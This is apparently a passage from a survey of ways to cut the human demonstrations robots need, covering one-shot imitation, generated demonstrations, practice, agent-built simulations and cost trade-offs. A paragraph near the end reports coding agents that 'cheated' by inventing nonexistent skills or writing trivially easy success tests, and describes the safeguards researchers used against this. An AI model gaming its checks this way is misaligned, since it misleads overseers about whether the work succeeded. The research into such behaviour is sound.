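The researchers then taught MT3 to do 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each, all recorded on one robot in 17 hours. They counted each pairing of a skill with a particular object as a task, so unzipping a round pink handbag is one task, while the skill of putting a plate on a coaster accounts for ten. The collection covers 534 skills and 402 objects, an average of about 1.9 demonstrations per skill.

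MT3 was tested twice on every task, with different lighting, 5 to 20 other objects in view and the target object turned by up to 45 degrees. It succeeded in 78.25% of 2,000 rollouts. On 100 further tasks with objects it had no recordings of, it succeeded in 68% of 200 rollouts.

Each task is a single interaction. For "place mug on coaster", the robot starts with the mug already in its gripper. Making toast and serving it takes at least three such tasks: putting the bread in the toaster, taking it out and placing it on a plate. If each independently succeeded 78.25% of the time, the robot would complete all three 48% of the time.

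An evaluator reviewed the failures on the 1,000 tasks. These were the most common causes.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of the object's pose | 23.9% |
| Wrong demonstration chosen | 22.3% |
| Object in the gripper held differently from the demonstration | 20.2% |
| Object not separated correctly from its surroundings | 19.5% |

MT3 succeeded more than 80% of the time at wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, where a small error in position rarely matters. It had trouble with plugs and small keys, which need alignment to within millimetres. The pose estimator relies on an object's overall shape, so it could overlook a kettle's spout and turn the gripper the wrong way round.

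MT3 can't correct a movement while replaying it. If a key starts 3 millimetres out of line with its hook, it stays that far off. Soft objects were difficult for the same reason. The robot often failed to put a book into a backpack because the book has to lift the flap, and flaps that look alike can bend differently. MT3 also can't blend two recordings. If a new jug needs a tilt halfway between two demonstrated tilts, the robot uses one or the other. A cloned policy can in principle learn both to correct its movements and to blend demonstrations, which is another reason to expect it to gain more from a large and varied collection.

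Other methods add some correction during the movement. *POIL* (2026) tracks points on the object and adjusts the gripper to follow them. *VLBiMan* (Zhou and Jia, 2025) adapts a single demonstration for two-armed robots and recalculates the gripper's target if someone moves the object during the approach. A person still checks and adjusts where the software divides the demonstration, so each new task takes more work than the recording alone.

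### Turning ten demonstrations into a thousand

The same geometry can produce training data for a cloned policy. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, did this mostly in simulation.

1. A person records about ten demonstrations of a task. Software cuts each one into segments that involve one object at a time, such as picking up a coffee pod and putting it in the machine.
2. The simulator puts the objects in new positions.
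3. For each segment, the software chooses a recording and shifts it so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the object.
4. The robot carries out the shifted segments, with straight movements in between.
5. If the attempt completes the task, the software saves it as a new demonstration. If not, it discards the attempt.

*MESA* (2026), a test of how well robots generalise that also uses MimicGen, gives the calculation for step 3. In words, it is

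new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

where each pose is a matrix that holds a position and an orientation. The last two factors give the gripper's pose as seen from the object. The first puts it back into the room, wherever the object is now. MT3 uses the same calculation for its starting pose. But MT3 needs to know the object's pose every time it acts, whereas a policy trained on MimicGen's data needs only its cameras. Such a policy can also respond to what it sees during the movement.

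Mandlekar and colleagues turned about 200 human demonstrations of 18 tasks into over 50,000. For most tasks, they turned 10 demonstrations into 1,000 for each version of the task. If each demonstration took a minute to record, recording 1,000 by hand would take almost 17 hours, compared with 10 minutes for the original 10.

| Task | Success with 10 human demonstrations | Success with 1,000 generated from them |
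|---|---|---|
| Putting a square nut on a rod | 11.3% | 90.7% |
| Threading a needle | 19.3% | 98.0% |
| Assembling three pieces | 1.3% | 82.0% |
| Sorting objects into bins | 0.0% | 50.7% |

These figures are probably somewhat high because each is the best result from several checks during training, but the gains are far too large for this selection to explain.

The ratio of 250 to 1 exaggerates the saving, because the useful comparison is with the number of human demonstrations that would work equally well. On most of the tasks compared, 200 generated demonstrations were about as good as 200 human ones. Those 200 were generated from 10 human demonstrations, so the saving is 20 to 1. The generated demonstrations all copy the same ten movements, so making more of them doesn't add new ways of doing the task. Going from 200 to 1,000 still helped a lot, but going from 1,000 to 5,000 helped little.

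The generated data also reduced the need for skilled operators and for new demonstrations on each robot arm. Policies did about as well when the original demonstrations came from inexperienced operators, perhaps because the software discards failed attempts. Demonstrations recorded on one robot arm produced data for three others, with success rates of 80% to 91% at putting the nut on the rod.

### What the software has to know

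MimicGen works only if someone supplies the order of the steps and the object that each one involves. It also requires the object's position at the start of each step, a signal that the step has ended, and a check on whether the whole attempt succeeded. A simulator already holds most of this information. On a real robot, the objects' positions must be estimated from camera images, and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt.

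Mandlekar and colleagues used a real robot to expand a small set of human demonstrations for each of two tasks. For stacking blocks, 10 demonstrations became 200 after 243 attempts. For putting a pod in a coffee machine, 10 became 100 after 192 attempts. Policies trained on the larger sets succeeded in 36% of 50 rollouts for stacking and 14% of 50 for the coffee task. Policies trained on the original 10 demonstrations never succeeded, even though the researchers tested them in a smaller area. A person no longer had to steer the arm to produce each new demonstration, but the robot still had to make hundreds of attempts.

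A low success rate when generating demonstrations matters much less in simulation than on a real robot. In one version of a gear assembly task, only 8.2% of attempts worked, so 1,000 demonstrations took about 12,000 attempts. At a minute per attempt, a real robot would have needed 200 hours. The policy trained on those demonstrations succeeded 76% of the time.

Every new task also needs its own original demonstrations. *MESA* recorded 1,125 for 80 one-armed tasks, or about 14 per task, and another 2,152 for two-armed tasks. It left out tasks where fewer than 10% of generated attempts worked.

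### Newer ways to multiply a demonstration

Some of MimicGen's successors need less human preparation. *OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single demonstration. A language model proposes the stages and the object for each one. The software then learns by trial and error where each stage should end and how to shift it, with success as the only reward. On nine simulated two-armed tasks, 98.4% of the generated attempts succeeded. Policies trained on them succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for policies trained on the same amount of data from DexMimicGen, a two-armed version of MimicGen. The tutor records only one demonstration per task, but the software needs a simulation of each task to practise in.

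*Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (Heppert, Nguyen and Valada, 2026) describes Real2Gen, a system that needs no robot for the recording because a person does the task once with their own hands. Real2Gen transfers the relevant information to a simulator, where a program performs the task as many times as necessary. On three tasks, the resulting policies raised success by an average of 26.6% over a recent alternative. The researchers then took a policy trained only in this simulation and ran it on a real robot.

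A planning program can even replace the original demonstration. In one comparison in *DemoStream* (2026), policies trained on a planner's movements succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 34% for MimicGen's. (Section 11 covers practice in simulation, including simulations built by coding agents.)

A much simpler method is to film each demonstration from several directions. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning*, placed four extra cameras around the usual one, each 15 degrees away, and treated each view as a separate demonstration. The trained policy needs only one camera. They tested the method on three of robomimic's simulated tasks. On Lift, five cameras raised success with 10 demonstrations from 69% to 85%. The table shows the results for the other two, Square and Can, which section 6 describes.

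| Human demonstrations | Square, one camera | Square, five cameras | Can, one camera | Can, five cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 18% | 18% | 37% |
| 25 | 26% | 39% | 54% | 68% |
| 50 | 42% | 58% | 72% | 85% |

On both tasks, 25 demonstrations filmed with five cameras worked nearly as well as 50 filmed with one. The extra cameras therefore almost halved the number of demonstrations needed, although each demonstration produced five times as many training examples. The added examples only show the same movements from new angles.

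### Learning from an example at run time

A language model can often do a new task after reading an example of it, without the weight changes that fine-tuning involves. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to bring this ability, called in-context learning, to robots. The policy receives a demonstration as an extra input while it acts. MT3 is a simple version of this idea, but other systems use a network that has learned to use an example.

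Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained such a network in *ContextFlow*. During training, it receives the current camera images and a demonstration of the same task, and learns to predict the tutor's next actions. At run time, it receives a demonstration of a task that wasn't in the training data, condensed to 8 moments of video and 128 positions and actions.

The researchers tested it on four new simulated tasks, with 50 rollouts each. The new tasks resembled the training tasks. For example, one was to put milk in a basket, after training on the same task with other groceries. They compared it with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and with ICRT, an earlier in-context method.

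| Policy | What it received for each new task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| ICRT | One demonstration at run time | 38.5% |
| π0 | A written instruction | 44.5% |
| π0, fine-tuned | An instruction, and one demonstration for training | 72.5% |
| ContextFlow | An instruction, and one demonstration at run time | 73.5% |

ContextFlow therefore matched fine-tuning on the same demonstration, without that training. It relied heavily on the demonstrated movements. Success fell to 29% without the recorded positions and actions, but only to 64.5% without the written instruction.

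On a real two-armed robot, ContextFlow succeeded in 25 of 60 rollouts on six new combinations of object and task, and ICRT succeeded in 2. The robot had already learned from 1,318 demonstrations of related tasks. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly handles new objects and arrangements. In a third group of simulated tasks, it never succeeded at the new ones until they added a large collection of other tasks to the training data, which raised success to 29%.

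Companies have since reported broader abilities with far more training data. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, it averaged 59% on ten simple tasks, and fine-tuning it with ten training updates on five minutes of data raised the average to 83%.

Skild AI trained two models on the same data and gave one a video of each task and the other a written instruction. eesel AI's *Skild AI S1* reports their success rates on tasks lasting four to eight minutes. On tasks from the training data, the model with the video succeeded 96% of the time and the model with the instruction 89%. On new tasks, the rates fell to 66% and 9%.

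Ambiguous language may explain part of that gap. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or how to arrange the jars. If so, demonstrations will still be useful for showing a robot what its owner wants, even after it has learned all the necessary movements.

Skild AI pretrained its models on 100,000 hours of data. Recording 200 demonstrations of a task takes about 3.4 hours at Dreczkowski and colleagues' pace. If the pretraining data cost as much per hour to record, it would pay for itself after replacing the demonstrations for about 30,000 new tasks. One laboratory is unlikely to teach that many tasks, but a company that sells the same model to thousands of customers might.

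### Which costs remain?

| Method | What it reduces | What each new task still needs |
|---|---|---|
| MT3 | Demonstrations, to as few as one, and all retraining | A recording, and a movement that works without correction |
| MimicGen | Demonstrations, to about ten | Those ten, a list of steps, a simulated scene and a test for success |
| OneDemo | Demonstrations, to one, and work on dividing them into steps | A recording, a simulated scene, a test for success and practice |
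| Extra cameras | Demonstrations, by almost half in two simulated tasks | The other half, and training |
| ContextFlow | Demonstrations, to one, and retraining for similar tasks | A recording, and earlier demonstrations of related tasks |

All of these methods reduce nₖ, the number of demonstrations per task in section 1's formula. Only *DemoStream*'s planner reduces it to zero, and it needs a simulation instead. With the others, the total number of human demonstrations still grows in proportion to the number of tasks, though at a much lower rate.

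The effort of checking, V, falls much less. Dreczkowski and colleagues recorded 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, then ran 2,200 rollouts to test how well the robot had learned them. If each rollout took a minute, including putting the objects back, testing took about 37 hours, more than twice as long as teaching.

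## Can practice and simulation replace human demonstrations?

A robot can learn by practice to reopen an empty gripper or free a jammed peg, so nobody has to demonstrate these recoveries. The usual method is to train a policy by cloning some demonstrations, then improve it by reinforcement learning. Someone still has to define success for each task and check for it.

### Why clone first?

In many robot tasks, the only reward is 1 for finishing and 0 for failing. A learner that never finishes gets only zeros, so it can't learn which decisions to change. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions with three options each, and only one option is right each time. A policy that chooses at random succeeds once in about 3.5 billion attempts. A cloned policy that chooses correctly 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), so it soon has some successes to learn from.

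A simple form of reinforcement learning then uses the cloning objective from section 1 with two changes. The actions come from the policy's own attempts, and each one has a weight, Aᵢ:

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ Aᵢ ln π(aᵢ | oᵢ, θ)

The weight is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. At a 12% success rate, every action in a successful attempt has a weight of 0.88, and every action in a failed one has −0.12. Training makes actions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Once the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9, so each failure changes the policy nine times as much as a success. Cloning is the case where every action is the tutor's and every weight is 1.

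If the gripper misses a cup, reopens and then picks it up, both the miss and the reopening get a positive weight, although no tutor showed the reopening. The learner needs many attempts to work out which of the two helped, and this is one reason practice takes so long.

Demonstrations can also provide easier starting points for practice. Google DeepMind's DemoStart (2024) practises in simulation, starting from easy situations and moving on to harder ones. It needs only a few simulated demonstrations and succeeded over 98% of the time on several simulated tasks, including tightening a nut and bolt.

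### SAILOR

A learner can also infer a reward from the demonstrations. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* describes a system, SAILOR, that learns to correct its own mistakes without a hand-written reward or further help from the demonstrator.

1. A diffusion policy clones the demonstrations and then makes some attempts of its own.
2. A world model learns from both to predict what will happen after an action.
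3. A reward model learns to give higher scores to situations from the demonstrations than to situations from the robot's attempts.
4. When the robot acts, the policy proposes a plan of eight actions. A planner tries out 256 small changes to it inside the world model and shifts the plan towards the changes that score best.
5. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.
6. The new attempts go into the training data. From time to time, the policy also learns to copy the corrected plans, much as in DAgger but with the planner as the tutor.

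For a plan of k actions, the score is

score = R(z₀) + γR(z₁) + … + γᵏ⁻¹R(zₖ₋₁) + γᵏV(zₖ)

where z₀, z₁ and so on are the predicted situations, R is the reward model's score and V estimates the rewards that will follow the end of the plan. The constant γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

In an example with invented scores, a plan has two actions and γ = 0.9. The policy's own plan closes the gripper beside a cup, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 and a V of 1, so it scores 0.2 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.10. Moving the gripper two centimetres to the left raises the second reward to 0.5 and V to 3. The score is then 0.2 + 0.45 + 2.43 = 3.08, so the planner shifts the plan to the left.

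The researchers tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, including robomimic's Lift, Can and Square. It did better than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations, especially when there were few of them. The diffusion policy stopped improving at about 100 demonstrations, and even with 200 it did worse than SAILOR did with about a tenth as many.

SAILOR also needed much less practice than a method that learned a reward but had no world model for planning. That method did worse even with five times as many attempts. This difference would matter more on a real robot, where practice is expensive.

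### Practice on real robots

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu and colleagues at Berkeley trained real robots for 1 to 2.5 hours per task. The robots started with a small set of demonstrations, and a person could take over during practice to correct the robots. Compared with imitation learning, success rates doubled on average and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast.

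The tasks included flipping an egg in a pan and fitting a timing belt, a floppy loop that was the hardest to handle. Luo told The Robot Report that he had to "babysit" the robot for perhaps the first 30% of training and could gradually pay less attention after that. For a task that takes 2.5 hours to train, that would be about 45 minutes of close supervision, though someone still had to be nearby for the rest.

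Physical Intelligence applied this approach to a vision-language-action model in 2025. Its method, RECAP, trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and people's corrections during those attempts. A separate network estimates whether each action made success more likely than expected, and the policy receives that estimate as an extra input during training. When the robot is working, the software always sets this input to "good", so the policy can learn from bad attempts without copying them. The trained model, π∗0.6, made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

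Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, can also manage the practice. In NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* (2026), agents first write software that resets the scene, enforces safety limits and checks for success, and people review it until it works reliably. The agents then try to improve the policy on real robots without further help. They can choose their own training methods, including cloning and reinforcement learning. The project page reports a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie.

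*ENPIRE* treats the human work as a one-time effort because every robot and training method can reuse the result. That is true within a single task, but the work still grows with the number of tasks because each new one needs its own way of resetting the scene and its own test of success.

Agents can also practise without training a policy. 智东西's *清华姚班、哈佛学霸，让机器人自己写代码、练技能，终于不用人手把手带了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the system behind *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (section 5) learned to put a banana in an air fryer. The agent took 44 minutes and wrote 23 scripts to analyse the scene before it first grasped anything. It then turned what had worked into a program that the robot could run quickly. A tutor working at Dreczkowski and colleagues' pace could give about 43 demonstrations in 44 minutes, but the agent learned without a tutor.

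### Simulations built by coding agents

A simulator can run many attempts at once, but someone has to build it. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, points out that capturing the properties that determine success is labour-intensive. In a wiping task, for example, the softness of the sponge matters a lot, but its colour hardly matters.

Older systems needed demonstrations as well as a simulation. MIT's *Precision home robots learn with real-to-sim-to-real* describes one that needed a few human demonstrations and up to three days of computing to train a policy.

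AI agents can now do much of the work of building simulations. MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* describes SceneSmith, which makes a simulated room from a written description, though a single scene can take several hours. Another system, Agentic Real2Sim, turns a recording of a real robot into a simulation. In a test reported in *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026), it converted 44 of 50 recordings, with a median time of 46 minutes. At that rate, converting recordings of 1,000 tasks would take about 770 hours of computing. The test left out an adjustment that the official version makes so that grasps succeed. The need for that adjustment suggests that the reconstructed positions aren't always accurate enough to grasp an object.

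*GaP* (Graph-as-Policy), by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), lets agents write the robot's program and rehearse it in simulation. The method is for jobs that a robot repeats many times with some variation, such as packing groceries.

1. People supply a written instruction, 3D models of the objects, the range of positions they may be in and a measure of success.
2. Agents divide the task into parts and connect ready-made skills into a program. The library has 51 skills, such as finding an object in an image or planning a grasp.
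3. The software builds a simulation from the 3D models and runs the program on many random arrangements.
4. The agents look for the causes of failures and edit the program.
5. The system rejects an edit if it lowers the success rate or speed on 100 new arrangements.
6. When the program stops improving, the robot runs it without the agents.

One task was to turn on a stove, put a pan of popcorn on it and turn the stove off. The first program succeeded in 33% of simulated attempts, and most of the others failed because the gripper didn't grasp the pan. The agents first changed how the program planned the grasp, then set the vision software to look for the handle, and finally adjusted where the robot put the pan down. After ten rounds and up to 150 minutes, the program succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts and 18 of 20 attempts on a real robot.

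| Task on a real robot | GaP | TiPToP |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a chosen item in a basket | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Packing groceries | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Making popcorn | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The table compares GaP with TiPToP, a planning system, while the simulated tests compare it with cloning. In those tests, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on demonstrations put the right item in the basket 96% of the time in the standard scenes, but only 15% of the time when the item and basket swapped places. GaP succeeded 97% of the time after the swap. However, GaP had 3D models of the objects, and the positions hardly varied in the demonstrations that π0.5 learned from.

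The popcorn task is also the only one where rehearsal was shown to raise the success rate. On the two grocery tasks, the first program already worked so well that Chen and colleagues used rehearsal only to make it faster. Much of the success therefore came from the ready-made skills and the 3D models.

GaP also plugged in USB-C cables on a real robot, succeeding in 121 of 130 attempts. Like cloned policies, though, programs lose reliability over long tasks. When the robot had to fill all seven sockets in ascending order, 32 of 35 insertions worked, but it completed the whole sequence in only 2 of 5 runs.

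The Berkeley team has since stopped using the 3D models. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026), in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* ("AI agents help robots learn new skills quickly, with less training data and manual programming"), describes a robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot doing the task. In less than an hour, the model built a simulation that included the way the sponge deforms. It then wrote a program and improved it in simulation, and the real robot wiped the rod successfully. The task still took one recording, instead of hundreds.

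The same report says that Ambi Robotics has used the approach to update about 30% of its parcel-sorting robots in the US. In tests, each updated robot sorted over 15,000 more parcels a year, or about 40 a day.

*Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an IEEE Spectrum article on Chen and Xie's research. In that research, agents also write the reward functions, but in GaP people supply the measure of success.

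Simulation can also train a general policy instead of a program for one task. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, tested its simulation-trained MolmoBot models on real robots, with unfamiliar objects and rooms. Without fine-tuning, the best one was competitive with π0 and π0.5. In *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), World Labs reconstructs one real task in simulation, creates thousands of variations of it and trains a policy without any real-world training data. The company says the robots then work reliably for hours.

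Some general models may not need practice or simulation either. Le Fil Robotique's *À propos des politiques de manipulation à base d'agents* (2026) summarises a paper on AMP1, in which a general AI model controls the robot directly, as in RoboHarness (section 5). Without demonstrations or training on the tasks, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts across 12 tasks on real robots. In a simulated test of 120 tasks, it succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the best vision-language-action model. If these results hold for more demanding tasks, most of the work of adding a task will be describing it and checking the result. Coding agents had more mixed results on ManiLadder (section 4), where they solved a Rubik's cube task but struggled to reshape clay.

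### The same shift in language models

Language models went through a similar change. Developers first train a model to predict text, then often fine-tune it on answers written by people. This supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, where the observation is the question and the answer so far, and the action is the next word.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) hired about 40 people to write answers and to rank answers that the model had produced. Ranking two essays is much quicker than writing a good one. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, using the same formula as T-REX in section 6, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

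DeepSeek-R1 (2025) relied on rewards that software could assign. For maths problems, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for coding problems it ran tests. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any worked solutions to copy. Its score on a maths competition for school students rose from 15.6% to over 70%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned the final model on thousands of examples, another case of cloning before practice.

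*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* uses this history to argue that robots will need practice too, since copying alone wasn't enough even for language. The comparison leaves out the work of checking whether a robot has succeeded at each new task. A program that compares final answers can check any maths problem with a known answer, so adding another problem takes very little work. A new robot task may need its own test, because a test for whether a towel is folded doesn't help to check whether a cable is plugged in.

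### What does the exchange cost?

Practice adds two kinds of human work to the formula in section 1. For each task, someone spends sₖ hours defining success and building a way to check it, and pₖ hours supervising the practice:

C(K) = Σₖ (nₖ × tₖ + sₖ + pₖ) × w + V

At Dreczkowski and colleagues' pace, 200 demonstrations take 3.4 hours and 20 take 20 minutes. If practice replaces the other 180 demonstrations and needs 45 minutes of supervision, it saves human time only when defining and checking success takes less than about 2.3 hours. That is plenty of time to define and check "the ball is in the basket", but it may not be enough for "the shirt is neatly folded".

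Computing also costs money. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, reports that one run of Eurekaverse, which generates simulated training environments, took about $15 in language-model fees and 24 hours on eight graphics processors. At an assumed $1 per processor per hour, the total is about $207. By comparison, paying a tutor $30 an hour to record 200 demonstrations costs about $102.

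Defining success often involves choices that nobody has to make explicitly when giving a demonstration. GaP's measure combines reliability and speed:

J = (w_s × success) + (w_t × throughput)

where throughput is the number of successes per hour and people choose the two weights. Suppose one program succeeds 95% of the time and takes a minute per attempt, and another succeeds 90% of the time and takes 40 seconds. Their throughputs are 57 and 81. With w_s = 1 and w_t = 0.001, the slower program wins by 1.007 to 0.981. With w_t = 0.01, the faster one wins by 1.71 to 1.52. If a failure means a broken jar, the second set of weights is probably wrong.

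The check can also make mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 automatic judges, all based on vision-language models, that decide whether a robot has completed a task. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. Suppose a judge classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and a policy succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. The judge accepts about 15 of the successes and 18 of the failures, so more than half the attempts it accepts are failures. If the policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, only about 3% of those the judge accepts are failures. Such a judge is least useful at the start of practice, unless cloning has already made the policy fairly good.

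Rules written by people have faults too. In one analysis that Li and colleagues cite, about a quarter of failed attempts involved a test of success that contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction didn't mention.

Differences between simulators and the real world matter more for some tasks than others. Google DeepMind reported that a real robot hand succeeded 97% of the time at lifting and turning a cube, but only 64% at putting a plug in a socket, despite training under varied simulated conditions. In one of the Berkeley wiping tests, the robot misjudged the weight of the metal rod and knocked it over. The researchers gave the video of the failure to the AI model, which corrected the simulation and the program. Finding simulation errors this way is sensible only when failures do little damage.

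A learner may also find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Chen and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes "cheated" by inventing skills that didn't exist or by writing a test of success that was trivially easy to pass. GaP discourages this by separating writing a program from testing it. SAILOR checked for a related problem by letting the planner consider eight times as many plans as in training, which gave it more chances to find one that the reward model overrated. Performance didn't fall, but the planner makes only small changes to a cloned plan, which limits its chances of finding such plans.

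### When is a demonstration still cheaper?

A demonstration is often the quickest way to convey a task that is easy to do but hard to define. A person spreading peanut butter shows the robot how much to use and how close to the crust to spread it. To learn the task from rewards, the robot would need a test for a well-spread slice, and to practise it in simulation, it would need a model of how peanut butter sticks to a knife. An expert interviewed by Scientific American says Physical Intelligence used hundreds of demonstrations to teach this task and key insertion to robots without force sensors, which he had expected both tasks to need.

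Potter notes that demonstrations by teleoperation also stay within what the robot can physically do, because the robot has already made the movements. A simulated robot may learn a movement that real motors can't follow.

Practice is also a poor choice when failures are expensive or hard to undo. If a robot with a new policy drops a valuable vase once in 20 attempts, 100 practice attempts would break about five vases. A person could record 100 careful demonstrations without breaking any.

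The choice between simulation and demonstration also depends on how often the robot will do the job. A warehouse that packs the same range of groceries for years can spend a week building 3D models and writing tests that check whether the robot succeeded. Someone who wants a robot to water the plants during a two-week holiday would do better to show it once or twice, if the robot can already learn from so few examples.

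Many tasks need only a few demonstrations if the learner also practises. A tutor can record 20 in 20 minutes, which may be enough to get the first successes, and then spend the remaining time checking results. Nguyen's learners similarly alternate between practising and asking a tutor (section 9), but they choose between the two by learning progress, which requires a measure of how close each attempt came to its goal.
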